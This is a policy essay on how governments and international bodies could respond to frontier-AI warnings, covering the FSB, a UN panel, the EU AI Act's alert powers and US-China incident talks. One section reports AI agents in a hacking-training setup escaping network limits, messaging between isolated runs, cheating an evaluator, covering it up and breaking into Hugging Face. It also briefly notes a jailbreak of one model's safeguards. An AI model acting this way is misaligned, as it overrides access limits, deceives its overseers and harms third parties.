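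On 31 August, four and a half months later, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central-bank governors. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI. According to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), he asked governments to take appropriate steps "as a priority" to support the safe release and deployment of models. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also wanted financial firms and their technology suppliers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once.

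No other international body had made such a direct request about the release of AI models, and this one reached both Washington and Beijing. But finance ministers don't decide when an AI model goes on sale; in the United States, the Commerce Department had used that sort of power in June. The board's summary of the letter also mentions no measure, deadline or level of danger, so a minister who did very little could still claim to be taking appropriate steps.

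Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 the day after Bailey's letter, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies must have planned these launches before the letter, so it came too late to affect that month's models, and the launches are not evidence that governments ignored him.

The board then addressed financial institutions, over which its members have power. On 15 October it published twelve recommended practices for those that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). It dropped its July advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", and told firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. The summer's break-ins may explain the change, though the board had been working on the document before most of them became public.

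In mid-November the Financial Stability Board made AI one of its priorities for 2027. But according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), the danger it singled out was a surge in borrowing to fund AI investment, which companies might struggle to repay if AI earns less than they expect. That is a sensible concern for a financial watchdog, and its members know how to handle it. Nothing public suggests that any government has changed how it supervises the release of models because of Bailey's letter.

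### What METR saw before the break-in

From May to July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on hacking tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* outlines what went wrong. No person was directing the agents step by step. They found ways past the limits on their network access and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also cheated an evaluator, attempted to cover this up, and broke into some of the systems of both companies.

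The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. METR, which published its investigation the same month, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

METR had already reported publicly in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had cheated heavily on its tests, but no rule required anyone to assess what this meant or respond.

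OpenAI was by far the best placed to act. It controlled the test environment, and its agents had begun to misbehave in May, so its own logs could have revealed more than any outside test. METR's finding gave OpenAI at most a reason to read those logs sooner.

Nobody else could have done much. Britain's AI Security Institute could have asked OpenAI about its precautions but could not have ordered any. The European Commission did not gain the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August, a few weeks after the attack. The Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June to stop foreigners from using them, but this did not involve inspecting how the company ran its internal tests. Hugging Face had no reason to think it would be the target.

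An official with the right to question OpenAI could still have usefully asked what the cheating model could reach from inside its test environment. Answering would have taken some engineers' time, but if that time cost a hundredth as much as a break-in, a 1 per cent chance of a break-in would have justified the work.

The June finding may not have been strong enough to raise the chance even that far. METR had reported cheating by another OpenAI model, o3, a year earlier, and no known break-in followed. An official who demanded an inspection every time a model cheated would have ordered many that found nothing. So many false alarms would be tolerable if each led only to a question to the company, but not if each halted its research. It would also be unfair to say that governments ignored this warning, since it pointed to an attack only in hindsight.

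### The UN Panel's report and its brief

The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, ten days before the attack began. In the accompanying press release, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

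Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) records that Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official speaking for the EU, welcomed the findings as an important contribution and complained that governments were making decisions, or not making them, on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He said recent developments had shown the importance of sharing information quickly and preparing across borders. But he announced no new measures in response to the report, and those he listed, such as more supercomputers and the EU's existing AI rules, were all under way before the Panel reported.

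Five days is too soon to expect a new policy, and the EU already had stricter rules than most of the governments attending. The meeting was also meant for discussion and could not have produced instructions for anyone. Viola suggested judging it by how much it clarified and whether participants wanted to keep working together, and by that standard it may have succeeded.

The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in on 21 September, 67 days after the company's disclosure. Astronomers told governments about asteroid 2024 YR4 within three days of its crossing their notification threshold, but they had their own telescopes. The Panel has no right to demand a company's records, so it relied on disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI and on METR's investigation. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the Panel then took 26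 days to assess the evidence. With direct access to the logs, it could perhaps have reported in August.

The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), sets out the brief's two readings of the incident. In what it calls the default reading, people overlooked basic cybersecurity and safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities. The more serious concern is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

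These readings call for different responses. Governments could require better test environments within weeks if careless ones were the cause, but this would only delay the problem if the fault lies in how companies train their models. A minister deciding how much to spend on each response would need some idea of how likely each reading was, but the Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its mandate rules out recommendations, so it offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options.

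The Panel had good reason not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without precedent, but it could have estimated something narrower, such as the chance that another developer's agents would break out of a test within six months. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins of their own by then, which provided a rough rate to start from, and anyone could have checked the estimate by the spring. The Panel found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. That finding supports having a body that collects them, though the Panel did not draw that conclusion itself.

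Some members worried more about how people talk about the danger. At the launch, a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had claimed that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Joëlle Barral, the Panel member from Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times. Ressa objected to a debate that treats AI as either killer robots or unimportant. Bengio made a more tactical objection, that people who shout very loudly invite others to shout back.

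Barral's employer would gain from a calmer debate, but Ressa's and Bengio's would not, and Bengio is hardly complacent. Still, their caution made the Panel's message less clear. The Panel's press release that day included the statement that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". A finance minister who read that and then heard the warnings against alarm could have taken either as the main message.

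### Four requests in New York

Two days later the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. The brief can't have prompted it, because governments arrange such meetings well in advance. It also can't have prompted the Call for Control, which the Finnish and Norwegian leaders launched the day the brief came out. The break-in is more likely to have influenced both. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, addressed the Council, as did the head of the company whose agents had attacked Hugging Face.

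Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what the speakers wanted:

| Speaker | On incidents | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN Panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | International agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast and accurate reporting and classification | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
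| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of the full record of what an agent did | More use of open-source AI |

Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, went further than the Panel had when he asked the Council for a reporting mechanism. The Panel's own documents are not allowed to prescribe anything. His request may be the most direct effect the Panel has had so far, though he would very likely have been invited anyway.

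All four speakers wanted governments to share information about incidents, though they disagreed about much else. Delangue, for example, warned against science-fiction imagery and thought the greatest danger was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while others had none. The Panel had little to do with the executives' support. In June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already asked G7 leaders for an American-led coalition with binding rules, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

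The Council's members agreed on much less. The American representative opposed both global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and accused some major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. The American response six days later was national, with AI executives signing an accord at the White House to "self-police", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

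The EU's response was closer to an explanation. After the summer's break-ins, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An act-or-explain rule would have required her to give reasons. Others could then have asked her how the Act would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since EU rules do not even require an independent investigation of such an attack.

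### What the Paris signatories promised

President Macron's meeting on 9 November produced the first international text that combines independent evaluation, shared alerts and duties for developers. Its signatories committed to common evaluation standards and a public repository of results. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that they will also strengthen early-warning systems and exchange information about serious incidents, especially cyberattacks and loss of control. Under the text, developers should disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, support independent evaluation and build in ways to shut a model down.

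Much of this matches what the speakers had requested in New York, including incident sharing and common standards, and the Paris signatories cited the Council meeting. Arab48's list does not include the mandatory sharing of agent records that Delangue proposed or Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The overlap suggests that the September meeting had some useful effect, although the same companies helped shape both lists and would probably have asked for the same things in Paris without it.

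NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) quotes Macron's claim that he had secured commitments "from everyone", which overstated the support. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and a representative of Sierra Leone took part, but their countries were not among the six that signed. Arab48 found no official EU representative among the participants. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise. He plans to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

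The G20 plan could matter more than the signatures, because it would bring Bailey's request back to a group of governments that includes the American and Chinese ones. The commitments have not yet been tested. If a signatory's agents broke into another company, how quickly the six governments heard about it would be the first evidence of what the commitments mean in practice.

On 24 November, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and a multilateral framework with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He presented the Panel and the Geneva dialogue as the way to achieve these.

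The next day a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. The draft concerns developing countries' access to AI and the danger that a few companies and states will monopolise the technology. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. The draft responds to a real grievance, but not to the warnings about loss of control or cyberattacks, so it should not count as evidence of how seriously governments take those warnings.

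### An order that took days

The year's fastest government decision came in June, before the break-in, and no international body prompted it. Anthropic had shared Mythos 5 with selected organisations and then released Fable 5, a less powerful model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers showed that carefully worded requests could bypass Fable's safeguards and might make it help with a cyberattack. Within days of the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

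The department could move quickly because it had one company to address, legal powers over exports it could use at once, and a measure Anthropic could carry out in hours. It did not need to persuade another government or wait for a scientific consensus. No warning from the UN Panel or the Financial Stability Board has had any of these advantages.

The government decided quickly, but within a week more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter urging it to lift the restrictions. Network defenders had lost a tool for finding their own flaws, while attackers could turn to other models. The German Marshall Fund reports that Anthropic later ran tests in which every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who had none, also judge that the government overstated its reason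 for the order.

If so, the order was close to a false alarm. The weakness in Fable was real, but competitors' models shared it, so cutting off one company's models did little to address it. The restrictions did give Anthropic a strong incentive to fix it, and the company added more safeguards before re-releasing Fable on 1 July. Since the department did not publish its order, outsiders can't tell what evidence it had or whether it knew of something worse.

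In Europe, the suspension itself served as a warning about dependence on American AI. European governments had been using the tool for ten days when they lost it, and they seem to have needed no panel to interpret the loss. The German Marshall Fund thinks the suspension gave Brussels a new incentive to seek technological independence. In July the European Commission published an action plan to strengthen Europe's ability to evaluate advanced models and to create structured ways of getting secure access to them. Officials may have started on the plan before June, but its provisions on access fit what had just happened.

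An international body would not have sped up the Commerce Department's order, but it could have reduced how long the order lasted. Several AI security institutes could have tried the same requests on other companies' models the day the order came, and they would probably have known within a week whether only Fable had the problem. The department could still have acted first, as it did, and then had independent grounds to lift or widen the order well before the end of June.

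## What could oblige governments to respond, and would the United States and China agree?

The US Commerce Department could cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June because American law already let it control exports. An international body's warning would have no legal force unless governments granted it in advance. The EU's AI Act already connects a scientific warning to legal powers, but only loosely. Any global obligation that covered the leading developers would need the consent of Washington or Beijing. The two governments have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, but neither has publicly accepted a duty to act after an alert.

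### From publication to binding orders

A body that only publishes warnings relies on other people to pressure governments. If it announced that a model could break into hospital networks, an insurer might refuse to renew a hospital's policy until the hospital updated its software. Governments can easily agree to publication because it requires nothing of them.

Under an act-or-explain rule, a government that does not act on a warning must at least explain why. For AI, the rule would need a deadline of weeks, because a reply after the model's release would be of little use. A minister who had to justify herself only to the warning body could send a vague reply, but she would take more care if her own parliament and the governments at risk could question her.

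A rule could require governments to meet and discuss a warning, and the UN already has a version of this. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the secretary-general may bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting, and no country can veto that. António Guterres used the article over Gaza on 6 December 2023. The Council met two days later, and the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. A secretary-general could promise, without a new treaty, to use Article 99 whenever an AI warning reached a stated level. The Gaza case suggests that governments would meet quickly but might not agree on a response.

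Governments can avoid some of that deadlock by agreeing on measures beforehand, as aid agencies do when they agree to release money if a flood is forecast. Delo describes a possible basis for this in AI, a scheme that the Chinese developer Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are drafting. It would sort models into three zones. Developers could publish green models in full, but would release yellow models in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back red models until a review was complete.

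If governments adopted these zones, a warning could move a model into the red zone and automatically pause its release. Today ministers have to agree to start a pause, but under this system the pause would continue until they agreed to end it. Every false alarm would harm the developer, though. A pause that lapsed after a month unless officials renewed it would limit that harm.

Binding orders are the strongest option, and the UN Security Council can issue them to every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto such an order, so the Council could not realistically order either to stop a model. A binding order to the leading developers would have to come from a national government or, for sales in Europe, from the EU.

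### Europe's qualified alert

Article 90 of the AI Act allows a panel of independent scientists to send a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This panel advises the Commission and is separate from the UN Panel. It may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. It may also send one if it suspects that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, for example when a developer has not declared a powerful model.

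The standard of proof is low, since the scientists need only a reason for suspicion. But the words "concrete identifiable" probably exclude general unease about the pace of AI. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact at the developer. It could meet these requirements for a model that had broken into a simulated hospital network.

The Commission could then use three sets of powers:

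- Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information from the developer. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", and the scientists can ask the Commission to request information that they need for their own work.
- Under Article 92 it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can demand access to the model and even to its source code. The article specifically mentions a qualified alert about a concrete risk as grounds for testing.
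- Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce the risk if the tests have produced "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

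However, the Commission has to do very little when an alert arrives. Under Article 90, it "may" use its powers after informing a board of member states' representatives, but it has no deadline and does not have to explain why it did nothing. By contrast, under the EU's approach to financial risks, recipients of a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board must reply but face no fine. Combining the two approaches would give the scientists a recipient with both the power to act and a duty to reply.

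It is unclear whether the scientists have sent any alerts. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts, so the scientists could have warned the Commission about OpenAI's agents without outsiders hearing of it.

The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is a gap for early warning. If the scientists learned in March that an unreleased model could attack hospitals, the developer's lawyers would probably argue that the Commission had to wait until the model went on sale in Europe. The Commission might answer that a developer's duty to assess risks starts before the sale, and the dispute could last weeks.

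### What a warned government could do

The available measures depend on where a government is, because some require power over the developer and others only over local hospitals or shops.

| Measure | Who could order it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell infrastructure operators to update or disconnect systems | Any government | Operators need to know what to repair |
| Require tests before release | The developer's home government; others for sales in their own market | Few governments have enough testers and computing power |
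| Delay or restrict a release | The developer's home government; others for their own market | Attackers can use the model from a country that allows it |
| Secure the model's weights | Governments where the developer stores them | Useless once thieves have a copy |
| Halt training | Governments where the developer or its data centre is based | A foreign rival may continue |

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A government can delay such a release but can't recall the model afterwards, so the warning has to come before publication. A company that keeps its weights private, like Anthropic, can switch off a model months after launch.

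The United States and China have by far the most options for responding, though neither has a clear procedure. The June order showed that Washington can restrict foreign access within days, but it is less clear that existing law would let it stop a company from training a model at home. Delo reports that the Chinese government has sent officials from the internet regulator and the main economic planning agency to AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. But at least four Chinese agencies share responsibility, so an alert from abroad could pass between offices before anyone acted on it.

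Some campaigners want all governments to use strong measures now, without waiting for a warning. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, urged every country to license AI companies and make them liable for harm. He also urged countries to halt the most dangerous work, particularly on AI that improves itself, and to bar companies from their markets if they could not meet basic safety requirements. A small country such as Moldova could pass a liability law or ban a product, but it could not halt training in California. Aguirre's list is more useful as a set of powers that governments could create in advance, for a later warning to trigger.

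### Washington's voluntary accord

The American government has mostly relied on companies' promises rather than legal powers. On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that he called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Delo points out that the accord commits companies to find and fix safety problems but neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets a deadline for reports. A company could therefore comply without ever telling the government about a dangerous model.

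In their article, the China specialist Lizzi C. Lee and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, who would have a clear mandate and a duty to report. This would remove the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own auditor.

The companies are also planning their own regulator. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by The Information that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the industry,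 but a federal agency supervises it, and the AI companies' plan so far includes no such supervision.

Trump has rejected international control even more firmly. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that needed watching. So an international body that could give orders to American companies is out of the question while he is president. A body that only sent warnings would probably meet less resistance, since his officials want such warnings from China.

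American policy may change, because members of Congress disagree about it. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative quoted by VOA, wants lawmakers to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her view is far from a majority position, but Republicans lost seats in November's midterm elections, which strengthened the administration's critics.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

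Talks between the United States and China have moved faster than either country's domestic law. Their negotiators first discussed AI on 20 September, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two leaders reached no formal AI agreement. The analysts argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

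An AI incident could easily look like an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by accident, as OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. He says it is unclear how one government would convince the other that nobody had ordered the break-in. A telephone call would help only if the two sides already had some reason to believe each other, and they would have more reason if their officials had already exchanged a dozen reports about minor incidents.

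The channel still lacks basic rules. In the same article, the fund manager Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has said that either government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no explanation in the public statements of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments also use different names for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

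Bessent hoped to settle more in November. In a speech on the 10th he promised an exchange of testing methods as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had set the next dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

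Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The presidents may well have agreed on what Bessent described, but if one side accused the other of breaking the agreement, neither could point to a text.

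### What China says it wants

Chinese officials welcome talks but oppose letting security concerns dominate them. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A week earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for more cooperation on AI while speaking to American visitors in Beijing, and had criticised the tendency to treat everything as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). His criticism is plausibly aimed at American limits on chip exports, which Washington tightened again on 16 November, three days before the presidents met.

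Chinese commentators have asked for more detail on incident reporting than the Americans have offered in public. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account run by China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two countries first define a "major risk", then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. These proposals are close to the rules a warning body would need. But a commentary doesn't commit the Chinese government, and the consequences it calls for would apply to China's own developers too.

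Some influential Chinese experts accept mandatory incident reports but oppose any general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where innovation continues alongside safety standards and mandatory incident reports. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered most. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

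So both governments could probably accept the weaker obligations, such as notification and perhaps shared definitions, but neither shows any interest in a foreign body that could stop a release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a topic that falls between these extremes. Each government could enforce the same list of tests at home without giving an outsider authority over its companies.

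### Britain and the G20

Trump and Xi are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to advance international standards and promote AI's benefits, such as better treatments for cancer and dementia.

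These aims are still general. Britain also chaired the G20 when it created the Financial Stability Board, which is an encouraging precedent, but that took a banking crisis and an American government that wanted the board. Burnham would have to work with an American government that rejects global regulation, and the G20 decides by consensus. He could reasonably aim for a common form for reporting incidents, because the United States and China have both endorsed the idea between themselves. A shared threshold for holding back models would be much harder to agree on.

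### Would a warning do any good?

Some governments could act on a warning even if the most powerful states ignored it. A warning about hospital networks, for example, would also go to governments that want to protect their hospitals and can do so without American permission. A government that ignores the body in public may still act on what it reads, particularly if its own agencies run the vulnerable software. Many people doubt that powerful states would listen at all, and Trump's speeches and the Security Council's record support them. This objection is much stronger for dangers that only the developer's government can stop, such as a reckless training run.

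Diplomats who worry about consensus fear that governments would negotiate over a warning until it no longer alarmed anyone. The simplest remedy is to let governments approve the criteria for warnings but not the individual warnings. If governments insist on voting on each one, the rule could be that a warning goes out unless they all vote against it. The World Trade Organization has used this rule for rulings on trade disputes since 1995. A ruling is adopted unless every member, including the winner, votes against it, so no country can block one alone. But the United States refused to approve new appeal judges, and the appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that dislikes an AI body's warnings could likewise refuse to approve its staff or budget, so the body would need terms of office and funding that no single country could block.

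A warning could also speed up the race it was meant to slow. If Beijing read that an American model could break into almost any network, it might push Chinese companies to catch up, and Washington would then cite their effort as a reason to hurry. Bessent has already made a similar argument, telling CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The risk is limited because companies announce most new capabilities themselves to attract customers, so a rival government rarely needs a warning body to learn of them. Reports of failures carry less of this risk, because no government wants to copy an agent that escaped and each has an interest in learning how to prevent the same accident. The risk still justifies keeping some test results confidential.

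Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has a good case for calling the AI Act sufficient, because no international body will soon have the Commission's power to demand documents, test a model and take it off the market. But the Act's exemption for testing before release covers the very stage at which last summer's agents escaped, and the Commission does not have to answer an alert. European law also does not protect countries outside the EU, such as Kenya. An international body could strengthen the Act rather than compete with it. The EU's scientists may base a qualified alert on information from elsewhere, so a warning from the body could reach the Commission within days, without a new treaty.

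If LeCun is right that the escapes were mostly engineering failures, an international body could still alert other developers to the fault, but a pause in training would waste money. The body would therefore need more evidence than an escape before asking for a pause.

### A body without the two leading powers

Governments that signed the September Call for Control could set up a body without waiting for the United States or China. They could buy access to released models and test them, compare incidents their ministries and companies had suffered, and warn one another's hospitals. If Australian officials had themselves found the OpenAI agent that got into their health data, they could have told their partners that same day what to look for.

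These countries also have some influence over foreign developers. Governments are large customers, and they could buy AI only from companies that gave the body's testers early access. The EU can restrict sales in a market of about 450 million people. But such pressure can backfire. In 2024 Meta withheld one of its models from the EU because it considered European regulation too unpredictable, so Europeans went without it while Meta carried on developing it. The Netherlands, which signed the Call, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and already restricts some exports of chipmaking equipment. Tighter limits would reduce the number of chips companies could buy in later years, which is too slow to stop a model due out next month.

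The body would be least able to warn its members about the dangers they most wanted to hear about early. It could not see unreleased models without the developer's permission, and it could not halt training in the United States or China. If an AI agent escaped from an internal test, the members would probably learn of it from a victim or a press release. They could still shorten the time between that report and their hospitals disconnecting vulnerable machines.
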